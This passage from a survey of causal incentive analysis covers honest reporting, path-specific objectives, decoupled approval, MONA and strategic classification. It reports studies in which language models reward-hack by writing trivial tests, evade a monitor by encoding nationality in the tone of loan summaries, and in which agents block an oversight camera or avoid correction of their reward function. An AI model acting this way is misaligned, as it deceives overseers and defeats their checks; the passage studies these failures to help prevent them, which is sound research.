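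The proof generalises this comparison. One objective rewards the most probable true answer, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. Their optimal policies are the same in every training environment but differ in at least one environment outside training. A system that competently pursues the second objective everywhere is therefore also optimal in training. If the training method does not distinguish between systems that are optimal in training, it may produce this one.

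The training objective in this case gives no incentive for dishonesty under the definition used for the grade predictor and the recommender, because honest answers are also optimal. A test for incentives would therefore find no problem. The system could still be dishonest in new situations, because the training reward does not determine how it behaves there.

#### Assumptions and ways round the result

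The theorem shows that a training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour cannot be certain to produce an honest system if the strategy is indifferent, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce any system that is optimal in training. The abstract states this result without the condition of indifference. The theorem does not give a probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator, and it does not show that real training methods are indifferent.

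The definitions also simplify the problem by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the system is never mistaken about its own observations. Each answer is a single best guess rather than a set of probabilities. Dropping the assumption of shared variables would probably not make the problem easier, because it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer about a variable missing from the system's own model. Unlike the impossibility proof, the theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the system's answer affects nothing else that matters for its reward, and that the best policy depends on the environment.

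A training strategy could fall outside the theorem by using more than a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback based on interpretability methods, which are meant to infer a system's beliefs from its internal workings. This would distinguish honest systems from evaluation simulators only if the system has beliefs that such methods can identify. A training method that reliably favoured honest systems for some other reason, such as their simplicity, would also fall outside the theorem, even if it used only behaviour. Developers would still need evidence that the method favoured honest systems, because an evaluation simulator might be simpler.

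Developers could also improve the evaluator. If it were right in every environment, the two objectives would never differ. Better instruments can make some latent variables observable, as the telescope did for Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from the orbit of Uranus. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about. Adding harder examples to the training data helps only if the evaluator judges them correctly. If it gets them wrong in a predictable way, training rewards the wrong answers.

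The results also apply to systems that only answer questions and do not pursue goals in the world, so building such a system would not avoid the problem. The payment schemes that economists use to elicit honest forecasts would not avoid it either, because they reward a forecaster for each honest report, usually once the true outcome is known, whereas developers want a trained system to remain honest when nobody will check or reward its answer.

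### Comparing the unwanted paths

In the fairness case, the unwanted causal path leads from race, through the school, to the decision, which is the predicted grade. In reward tampering, the unwanted path starts at the decision and leads to the reward through the reward function, its inputs or the people who correct that function. Shutdown involves paths both to and from decisions, because the system's earlier behaviour can influence the shutdown command, and its later decision should respond to that command.

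These differences affect what a designer can safely remove. The university could stop its predictor from responding to race by withholding the school, but the predictor would be less accurate. Withholding the command from the chatbot would defeat the chatbot's purpose, so the designer has to address its influence on the command instead. Feedback tampering raises a similar problem, because an agent that could not affect its user at all could not seek a correction either.

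Honest reporting has a different structure, in which the truth affects the reward only through the evaluator's judgement. The developers would like a direct arrow from the truth to the reward, but they have no way to create one. When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the diagram contains no harmful influence for the developers to remove.

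## Removing an incentive by changing the objective

To remove the recommender's incentive to change opinions, its designers have to change the score, because hiding an input, as the university could do with the school, does not remove that incentive. Fairness and safety researchers use the same calculation for this purpose, which splits an effect by causal path and counts only the acceptable parts.

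### Effects along chosen paths

A hypothetical employer hires 80 per cent of qualified men, 60 per cent of qualified women and 20 per cent of unqualified applicants of either gender. Among the applicants, 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women are qualified, so the employer hires 56 per cent of the men and 36 per cent of the women.

Gender affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. If the employer treated women as it treats men, but the women kept their own qualifications, it would hire 44 per cent of them. The direct path accounts for 8 points of the 20-point gap, and the path through qualifications for the other 12.

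Let $A$ be gender, $M$ qualifications and $Y$ the hiring decision, with $a$ for men and $a'$ for women. The direct effect is the nested counterfactual

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{a,\,M_{a'}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{a'}].$$

A path-specific effect, which Pearl defined in 2001, extends this to any selection of paths. Variables behave as if the cause had its new value $a$ along the selected paths and its baseline value $a'$ along all others. The effect is the difference between the resulting outcome and the outcome when the cause has value $a'$ along every path.

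In the recommender, the polarising post gains 0.40 through opinion and loses 0.10 directly, relative to the neutral post. Both amounts are path-specific effects.

### Limits on unfair paths

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along causal paths that someone has judged impermissible. They quote a US appeals court that asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Holding everything else the same isolates the direct path from race to the employer's decision.

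They also show that comparing hiring rates can hide the harm a conviction does. In their hypothetical data, an employer hires 5.95 per cent of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15 per cent of those without, so convictions appear to do no harm. But the employer prefers men, and nearly all the men have convictions while hardly any of the women do. If a trial assigned convictions at random, the employer would hire 3.5 per cent of people with one and 12.5 per cent of people without.

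Nabi and Shpitser's method starts from the probability distribution that describes the real data and looks for the closest distribution in which the forbidden effect lies between two limits, usually both zero. It makes its predictions from that "fair world", but new applicants still come from the real world. Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier method that repairs the training data without adjusting new cases, because it guarantees nothing about its decisions on those cases.

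They later moved from predictions to decision rules in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), written with Daniel Malinsky. According to a summary in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022), this approach also measures the forbidden effects and finds the closest distribution without them. Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) instead corrects the parts of each person's record that the attribute has affected along unfair paths, and bases the decision on the corrected record.

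Nabi and Shpitser's method limits the path-specific effect and finds the best predictions within that limit, whereas the safety version maximises the permitted effect. In practice, the more important difference is where the unwanted path lies. An unfair path ends at the system's own decision, so a hiring rule that stops using gender removes the direct effect. The recommender's unwanted path lies outside the system, in the user, and changing the objective does not stop posts from changing opinions.

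### Holding opinions fixed in the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example, because designers may be unable to rank them or may think it wrong to try. The market price of an asset is another, because a trading system that deliberately influenced it might be breaking the law. The paper's method removes the incentive to control the delicate part without specifying what that part should be like.

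1. The designer draws the causal diagram and divides the state of the environment into a delicate part $\mathbf{Z}$ and the rest.
2. The designer picks a default action $\bar{a}$ and estimates $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$, the values that the delicate part would take after it.
3. For each candidate action $a$, a simulation calculates the utility with the delicate part fixed at $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$, while everything else responds to $a$.
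4. Training maximises this simulated utility, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}}]$.

If the estimate in the second step depends on the candidate action, even indirectly, the incentive comes back. The most principled way to make the estimate is to simulate a trusted default policy. Where that is impossible, a designer can use a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or assume it keeps its present value.

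For the recommender, the default is the neutral post, which leaves the user calm. The last column changes one of the original click rates.

| Post | Actual click rate | Score with the user held calm | Same score, if calm users like polarising posts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Polarising | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Under the path-specific objective, the recommender compares 0.50 with 0.40, shows the neutral post and leaves the user calm. The owners give up 30 clicks per 100 posts.

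Suppose that calm users click on polarising posts with probability 0.60 instead of 0.40, perhaps because the headlines are better. The recommender compares 0.50 with 0.60 and shows the polarising post, and the user becomes just as agitated as before. The recommender no longer has an incentive to agitate users, since its score would be the same if the post left everyone calm, but it still agitates them as a side effect.

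Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but not under random fumbling. Users' opinions in the last column of the table are not stable. A designer can show that a system is unstable by finding one harmless-looking behaviour with a bad result, but nobody has a general way to prove stability.

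Longer sequences of decisions add a further difficulty. Suppose a good post today makes a user more likely to return tomorrow, which is acceptable, and returning affects both tomorrow's clicks and the user's opinions. The calculation then requires the clicks of a user who returned and the opinions the same user would have had after staying away. No experiment can observe both together. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls the graphical test for such cases the "recanting witness" because one variable, here whether the user returns, must take two incompatible values. Designers can still compute the effect in a simulator or under extra assumptions.

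#### Two early experiments

The first test in the 2022 paper is a small decision problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent whose score holds the person's position fixed takes the long way. If this agent makes random moves a tenth of the time and knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short way, because the path now counts as clear in its score too.

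The second test uses an existing simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and more loyal when they like their recommendations. The recommenders are small neural networks, and every ten steps the most successful ones replace the least successful. Farquhar and his co-authors treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as a fair reward for good service. They changed the score that decides which networks survive.

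Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the natural course of preferences reduced the drift in users' tastes. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty grew at about the same rate, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But preferences still drifted, even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which in this simulation is enough to narrow their tastes. These are toy systems, so the results show how the mechanism works rather than how well it would perform on a real platform.

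### Earlier objectives that cut a single path

Several older proposals are special cases. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that these proposals also need the stability condition, a requirement no one had acknowledged before.

In 2020 Carey and colleagues suggested rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path from posts through influenced opinions to the reward, but keeps the path from posts to predicted clicks. A comment on a later critique gives an example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click on cat posts half of the time. They click on a first panda post 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about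 0.97. If the score ignores the change of opinion, the panda posts score 0.66, so the recommender shows cat posts.

The same commenter warns that the method needs an accurate model of what each user thought before the recommender influenced them. Learning only from the first post each user sees would avoid contamination but discard most of the data.

Current-reward-function optimisation scores all future states with the current reward parameters $\Theta$. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent then gains nothing by flipping a parameter, because the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ no longer exists in the score. But the parameters in that example start out wrong, so the agent collects rocks. It may also avoid the user who would correct the parameters, because a correction would lead it to take later actions that score worse under the current ones. Removing this incentive as well requires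 the agent to plan as if a correction would not change its later actions.

In **decoupled approval**, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor for feedback on the other. Suppose that one action corrupts the supervisor's console so that every approval reads 10 instead of at most 1. Normally, that action would earn the 10. Under decoupled approval, the 10 goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so corruption gains no advantage over the alternatives. This cuts the path from an action through the feedback process to that action's own reward. An action can still corrupt the console by accident, and the feedback is then useless.

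### Predicting clicks in a world that never occurs

All these objectives except decoupled approval depend on a prediction about a situation that may never arise. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that this dependence can make the predicted-clicks proposal, which they call a "counterfactual incentive", fail.

One example is a video game in which an AI system chooses opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. A longsword and a flashy, expensive mace are equally good. If a new player loses to an expert using the mace, the player overrates the mace and buys one. The proposed fix is to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed, "everything else being equal".

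But the player has also learned something about how to fight with a mace. In Armstrong and Gorman's terms, the ranking and the knowledge have mutual information, because each reveals something about the other. The system's data include players who rank the weapons equally and know about swords, and players who overrate the mace and know about maces. The system must predict what a player who ranks them equally and knows about maces will do, but its data include no such players. The data therefore fit both a model in which purchases depend on the ranking and one in which they depend on knowledge. If the system uses the first model, the repair works. If it uses the second, it predicts that the player will buy the mace anyway and keeps choosing opponents with maces. When the flashy weapon is another sword, players learn the same skills from either opponent, so the problem does not arise.

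The recommender has this weakness because the combination behind the 0.40 in the table never occurs, so its records contain only click rates of 0.50 and 0.80. A learned model that attributes all the extra clicks to the post would estimate 0.80 instead of 0.40, and the "safe" recommender would show polarising posts exactly as before.

Some variation among users would help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose again that a fifth of users stay calm whatever they see. The recommender can now observe calm people looking at polarising posts. If those people are unusual, and click 60 per cent of the time because they find such posts funny, the model will learn 0.60 for everyone and choose the polarising post. Armstrong and Gorman make the same point with an artist who buys the mace for its looks, since the system might base its treatment of all players on that one unusual customer.

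In a comment on the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that removing a control incentive does not protect a variable from side effects, especially when it is statistically related to utility. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater, since the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The recommender example supports him. The theorem about the missing incentive still holds for the diagram, but it describes a system trained on the correct counterfactual score, which ordinary data may not determine. Armstrong's objection is weaker when designers know the mechanism, as when they freeze a reward function they wrote themselves.

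### Removing every path through the future

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does not require a model of opinions or any other delicate variable. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an undesired way by combining steps that would not be enough on their own.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

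$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$ and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. The overseer must not base approval on what actually happens afterwards.

The paper uses the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives to show which incentives MONA removes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, directed paths lead from an action through every later state to later rewards, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on each of those states. Under MONA, the only paths to utility go through the immediate state to the two rewards for that step. An incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step remains.

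#### Tests and shelved plans

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, which its code then passed. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests. Each method had ten runs.

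The other language-model experiment combines the fairness and safety problems in one system. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

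With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its summary was favourable for a Welsh teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, but raised doubts about an English teacher with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, performance fell sharply, which confirms a causal path from nationality to the decision. Under MONA, the same change made little difference, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

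The model still encoded nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it, so the hiding did not depend on the penalty. The researchers suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment is a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and score by pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for a neural-network agent from data the original researchers released.

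| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the agent showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result provides almost no evidence yet about whether learned approval is safe.

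The quality of the approval also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried basing approval on results, using the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. This restored the path that MONA was meant to cut. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable answer, and the decisions depended on nationality again. A fourth environment, in which two agents could collude in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion either.

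MONA divides paths by time, whereas a path-specific objective divides them by variable. In the example of the cat and panda posts, a MONA recommender would start with cats even without an approval reward, because the first cat post earns 0.50 and the first panda post 0.40. But if a polarising post agitates the user and gets the click in the same step, the score is still 0.80 against 0.50, and only an overseer's disapproval could change the choice. The MONA paper acknowledges that single-step hacks need other remedies.

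The MONA paper also acknowledges that the method can miss good actions whose value an overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later admired. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so MONA would have struggled to learn it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

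### Who chooses the paths

No theorem identifies the forbidden paths. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a fitness test that men pass more often than women. A path from gender through the test to the hiring decision may be acceptable for construction work but not for accounting. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise leaves the choice to ethical standards and context. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical matter. Their simulation protects users' tastes but lets the recommender cultivate loyalty, which someone worried about compulsive use might also forbid.

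As with the impact incentive, the result depends on the baseline, and choosing one is a moral decision even if it looks like a technical setting. The recommender chose the neutral post because the designers treated calm as users' natural state. If the company has shown polarising posts for years and uses that practice as the baseline, the score holds users' opinions fixed at agitated. The neutral post then earns 0.55 and the polarising post 0.80, so the recommender keeps choosing the polarising post. It has no incentive to control opinions under either baseline.

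In the hiring example, the direct effect of gender was 8 points with women as the baseline. With men as the baseline, the direct effect is how much their hiring rate would fall if the employer treated them as women. This effect is larger, at 12 points, because more men are qualified and the employer discriminates only among qualified applicants. A regulator who allowed a direct effect of up to 10 points would pass the employer on the first calculation and fail it on the second.

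## Incentives that a model creates for the people it judges

The grade predictor raises a child's predicted grade by 10 points if the child moves from school B to school A. Parents who know this may move house, pay fees or give a false address. The analysis so far has treated applicants' records as given when the system chooses its policy. But when people react to the policy, its designers also need to know what behaviour it rewards.

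Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters defined it in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant, who knows the classifier and the cost of changing each feature, makes whatever changes are worth their cost. The Jury wants the classifier that will be most accurate after those changes. Finding this classifier is NP-hard in general, but for a natural class of cost functions the Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result.

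In that game the Contestant's true label never changes, so every response is a deception. Later work, including *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), dropped this assumption because some things people do to get a better decision also make them better qualified.

### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat a person's response as an intervention on their own features in a structural causal model. A person with features $x$ who faces a classifier $f$ takes the action

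$$a^* \in \arg\max_a \; f(x+a) - c(a;x),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the action. If $\Delta(x) = x + a^*$ denotes the new features, the improvement that the classifier encourages is the average change in the true outcome $Y$:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{\Delta(X)} - Y\,].$$

A classifier encourages improvement if this number is positive and gaming if it is zero or negative. By this definition, even a classifier that nobody responds to counts as encouraging gaming.

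Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to raise their score also improve their skill. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions are gaming, because they raise the score without improving the skill. The same distinction applies to changing schools. In the diagram of the grade predictor, a path runs from school through education to grades, so moving to school A would raise a pupil's actual grade. If school A only selected stronger pupils, moving there would raise the predicted grade but not the actual one.

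A classifier can encourage improvement even if it uses only effects of the outcome. A driving test result is an effect of skill, but most learners find it easier to practise than to bribe the examiner. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical version, in which changing a cause and an effect together is easier than changing the effect alone.

### An exam and a project

A hypothetical university scores applicants on an exam and a project, with weights $w_E$ and $w_P$. Each applicant has one unit of effort to spend.

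| Effort spent on | Exam score | Project mark | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Coaching | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Studying raises an applicant's total by $w_E + w_P$ and coaching raises it by $2w_E$, so applicants study only if the project carries more weight than the exam. With weights of 0.6 for the exam and 0.4 for the project, coaching adds 1.2 and studying adds 1.0, so everyone chooses coaching and later performance stays the same. If the university swaps the weights, coaching adds only 0.8, so everyone studies and later performance rises by 1.

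Past records may not show which weights to choose. Suppose earlier applicants never used coaching and differed only in how much they studied, so that each applicant's exam score, project mark and later performance were the same number. Any two weights that add up to 1 would then have predicted performance perfectly. The records would look the same if the available shortcut were a ghostwriter who adds 2 to the project mark and nothing to the exam, but the university would have to put more weight on the exam. It therefore has to know which marks each kind of effort affects.

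Sometimes no weights can induce the effort the evaluator wants. If the exam were the only feature, coaching would raise the score twice as much as studying, whatever the exam's weight. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan describe the general case in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). If people can improve their features by moving effort from an intended activity to an unintended one, no decision rule can induce the intended effort.

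One common suggestion is to use only features that cause the outcome. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), the classifier then remains accurate when people adapt, because the relationship between causes and outcome stays the same, and people can improve their outcomes by changing those features. The university in the example can't follow this advice because it doesn't observe the cause, which is studying. It has to use two effects of studying, one of which is easier to fake.

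### From good incentives to causal direction

Miller and colleagues prove that this need for causal knowledge is general. In their "good incentives problem", one is given the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with a cost function, and must find a classifier with $I(f) > 0$ or report that none exists. They show that anyone with a procedure that always solves this problem could use it to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given the graph's skeleton (the list of directly connected pairs), by running the procedure once for each pair.

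For the link between open-source contributions and skill, the proof works as follows.

1. Make skill the outcome. Let people change their contributions for free, and make every other change cost more than a good score is worth. People will then change only their contributions.
2. If the arrow runs from contributions to skill, some classifier encourages improvement, and the procedure has to return one.
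3. If the arrow runs from skill to contributions, changing contributions cannot affect skill, because the graph has no cycles. The procedure has to report failure.

The answer therefore shows which way the arrow points. Observational data is not always enough to determine this, so a procedure that always succeeds must have causal information from another source.

The theorem assumes independent random terms, variables with a limited range, and people who respond at least approximately in their own interest. It also assumes that for every arrow $V \to W$, some way of setting $V$, possibly depending on the other observed variables, raises the average of $W$. This holds if each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise and the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It can fail when a cause affects only the spread of an outcome. For example, a larger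 stake in a fair bet increases the possible gain and loss but leaves the average outcome unchanged.

This theorem covers only the incentives a classifier creates for people. Everitt and colleagues rely on it for a broader claim, that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model, but they list its extension to other incentives as future work. Statistical relationships can be enough to infer value of information, as they are in the grade predictor. The theorem also applies to procedures that succeed on every problem, so it does not rule out a single university choosing good weights by luck. Miller and colleagues caution that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", because nothing prevents a designer from doing the causal analysis.

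One way to do this is for the university to use one set of weights this year and another next year, then compare how the two intakes perform. *Causal Inference under Incentives* (Harris and Syrgkanis) describes a 2022 paper that treats the published rule as an instrumental variable, something that influences behaviour but affects the outcome only through that behaviour. Standard statistical methods can then estimate which features affect the outcome. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) provides efficient algorithms for learning decision rules when people's changeable attributes affect their outcomes linearly.

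### Retraining on the reactions

Many organisations deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on newer data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this works. It calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

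Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data after the organisation starts using that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss $\ell$ on those data,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best model for the data that it produces itself, so retraining returns the same model:

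$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can be recast as an invented bank with two equally common types of borrower. If the bank charged everyone the same interest rate, 60 per cent of the riskier type and 40 per cent of the safer type would default. Instead, it bases each borrower's interest rate on its prediction. For every 10 points that the prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the resulting interest rate raises or lowers the default rate by 2 points. The bank first predicts that 60 per cent of the riskier type will default, and 62 per cent do. It retrains and predicts 62 per cent, and 62.4 per cent default. With further retraining, the predictions for this type settle at 62.5 per cent.

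| Model | Predicted default, riskier type | Actual default, riskier type | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two types. This makes its predictions less accurate estimates of the default rates, but pushes those rates further from 50 per cent, which makes individual defaults easier to predict. A bank that minimises performative risk therefore has an instrumental control incentive on its borrowers' defaults. A bank that only retrains its model also raises the default rate of the riskier type, but as a side effect, because it treats the latest data as given each time it retrains.

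#### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss function must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, which keeps the best model from moving far when the data shift a little. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the bank example, each round cuts the distance to a fifth of what it was.

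If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the simplest case, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the same problem can arise when an organisation acts on a cut-off, as many lenders and universities do, because a small change in the model can cause a jump in the data. It also reports a recent workaround by Gabriele Farina and Juan Perdomo. If a learning algorithm does nearly as well over time as the best single model would have done on the same data, choosing at random among the models it has used is approximately stable, however people respond.

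A stable model need not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is well behaved and the sensitivity is low. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems where retraining reliably converges to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any model.

#### A causal theory without a graph

Performative prediction doesn't require a causal graph. Perdomo and colleagues note that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ can be read as the distribution that results from the intervention $do(\theta)$, and their theorem needs only a limit on how much this distribution changes with $\theta$. If the university knew the distribution for each pair of weights, it would know how applicants would later perform under each, and could choose the weights that encourage studying without drawing a diagram. To know how much of any change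 came through a particular variable, it would need the nested counterfactuals of a structural model. To learn the distributions in the first place, it would have to try each pair of weights or make assumptions about how people respond, and a diagram could help with those assumptions.

The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover people who remember earlier models and respond to them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted combination of past ones.

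### When adapting costs some people more

Coaching costs money, so applicants who can easily afford it have a stronger incentive to use it. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) analyses a game in which an institution publishes a rule for judging applicants from two groups. Applicants can change their features but not their true qualifications, and changing features costs the disadvantaged group more. The institution knows both groups' costs but must apply the same rule to both.

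Suppose applicants with a true score of at least 50 out of 100 are qualified. To gain admission, members of group 1 will buy up to 20 extra points, while members of group 2, who pay twice as much per point, will buy up to 10. A cut-off of 70 would then admit all the qualified members of group 1 and no others, and a cut-off of 60 would do the same for group 2.

| Cut-off | Unqualified but admitted, group 1 | Qualified but rejected, group 2 |
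|---|---|---|
| 60 | True scores from 40 to 50 | None |
| 65 | True scores from 45 to 50 | True scores from 50 to 55 |
| 70 | None | True scores from 50 to 60 |

Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whatever penalties the institution attaches to the two kinds of error. Its best rule wrongly accepts only people from the advantaged group and wrongly rejects only people from the disadvantaged group. The proof covers a single score and, if costs are linear, any number of features. The shape of the costs can determine who bears the errors. If the groups are the same size, scores are spread evenly, both errors carry the same penalty, and each extra point costs more than the last, the institution chooses the strictest cut-off in this range and errs only by rejecting qualified people from the disadvantaged group.

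Hu and colleagues find cases where subsidizing that group to help it adapt benefits only the institution and leaves both groups worse off. In the example above, suppose the university thinks rejecting a qualified applicant is worse than admitting an unqualified one, scores are spread evenly and the groups are the same size. The university then sets the cut-off at 60. If a subsidy cuts group 2's costs by a third, its members can buy up to 15 points, and the university raises the cut-off to 65. It now admits fewer unqualified applicants from group 1. It admits the same people from group 2 as before, but someone in that group with a true score of 55 has to buy 10 points instead of 5. This costs a third more even at the lower price, and nobody in either group gains from the change.

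*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a classifier as the average cost that qualified people, those with a positive true label, must incur to be accepted. The social gap is the difference in this burden between two groups. If an institution raises its cut-off to improve accuracy when people game the classifier, the social burden rises. The gap also widens if the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores, or if both groups have the same scores but one has higher costs of changing them. In the second case, if one group's costs are twice as high, its burden is also twice as large, so the gap equals the other group's burden and grows with it.

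They illustrate this with 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on this scale for a prime-rate loan. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If each point costs a fixed amount to gain, the social gap between the two groups grows with every increase in the cut-off, and grows faster when points are more expensive. The analysis used real scores but assumed how borrowers would respond, since nobody measured whether they tried to raise their scores or what they paid to do so.

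Both analyses hold people's qualifications fixed, so they treat all effort as wasted. If some of that effort were studying, a higher cut-off might also leave people better qualified, and a subsidy for studying might help the group that received it. Milli and colleagues also assume a cost function in which a change takes more effort the more it raises a person's apparent chance of a good outcome. Miller and colleagues later showed that building a causal version of such a function requires the same knowledge of the directions of causal arrows as designing good incentives.

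### People with the wrong causal model

All these models assume that people know what their actions will achieve. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys research on people who are mistaken about what causes what. A firm that advertises heavily every December, for example, may credit its campaign with holiday sales that would have happened anyway. An applicant could make the same mistake about coaching if most successful applicants come from families rich enough to pay for it.

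Such mistakes can defeat a well-designed rule. With weights of 0.4 for the exam and 0.6 for the project, studying earns 1.0 and coaching 0.8. But an applicant who thinks studying helps only with the exam expects it to earn 0.4, so they choose coaching. No change to the weights would persuade this applicant to study, because they believe coaching helps twice as much with the exam and studying doesn't help with the project. The university would have to correct the belief, for instance by publishing evidence that students who study more produce better projects.

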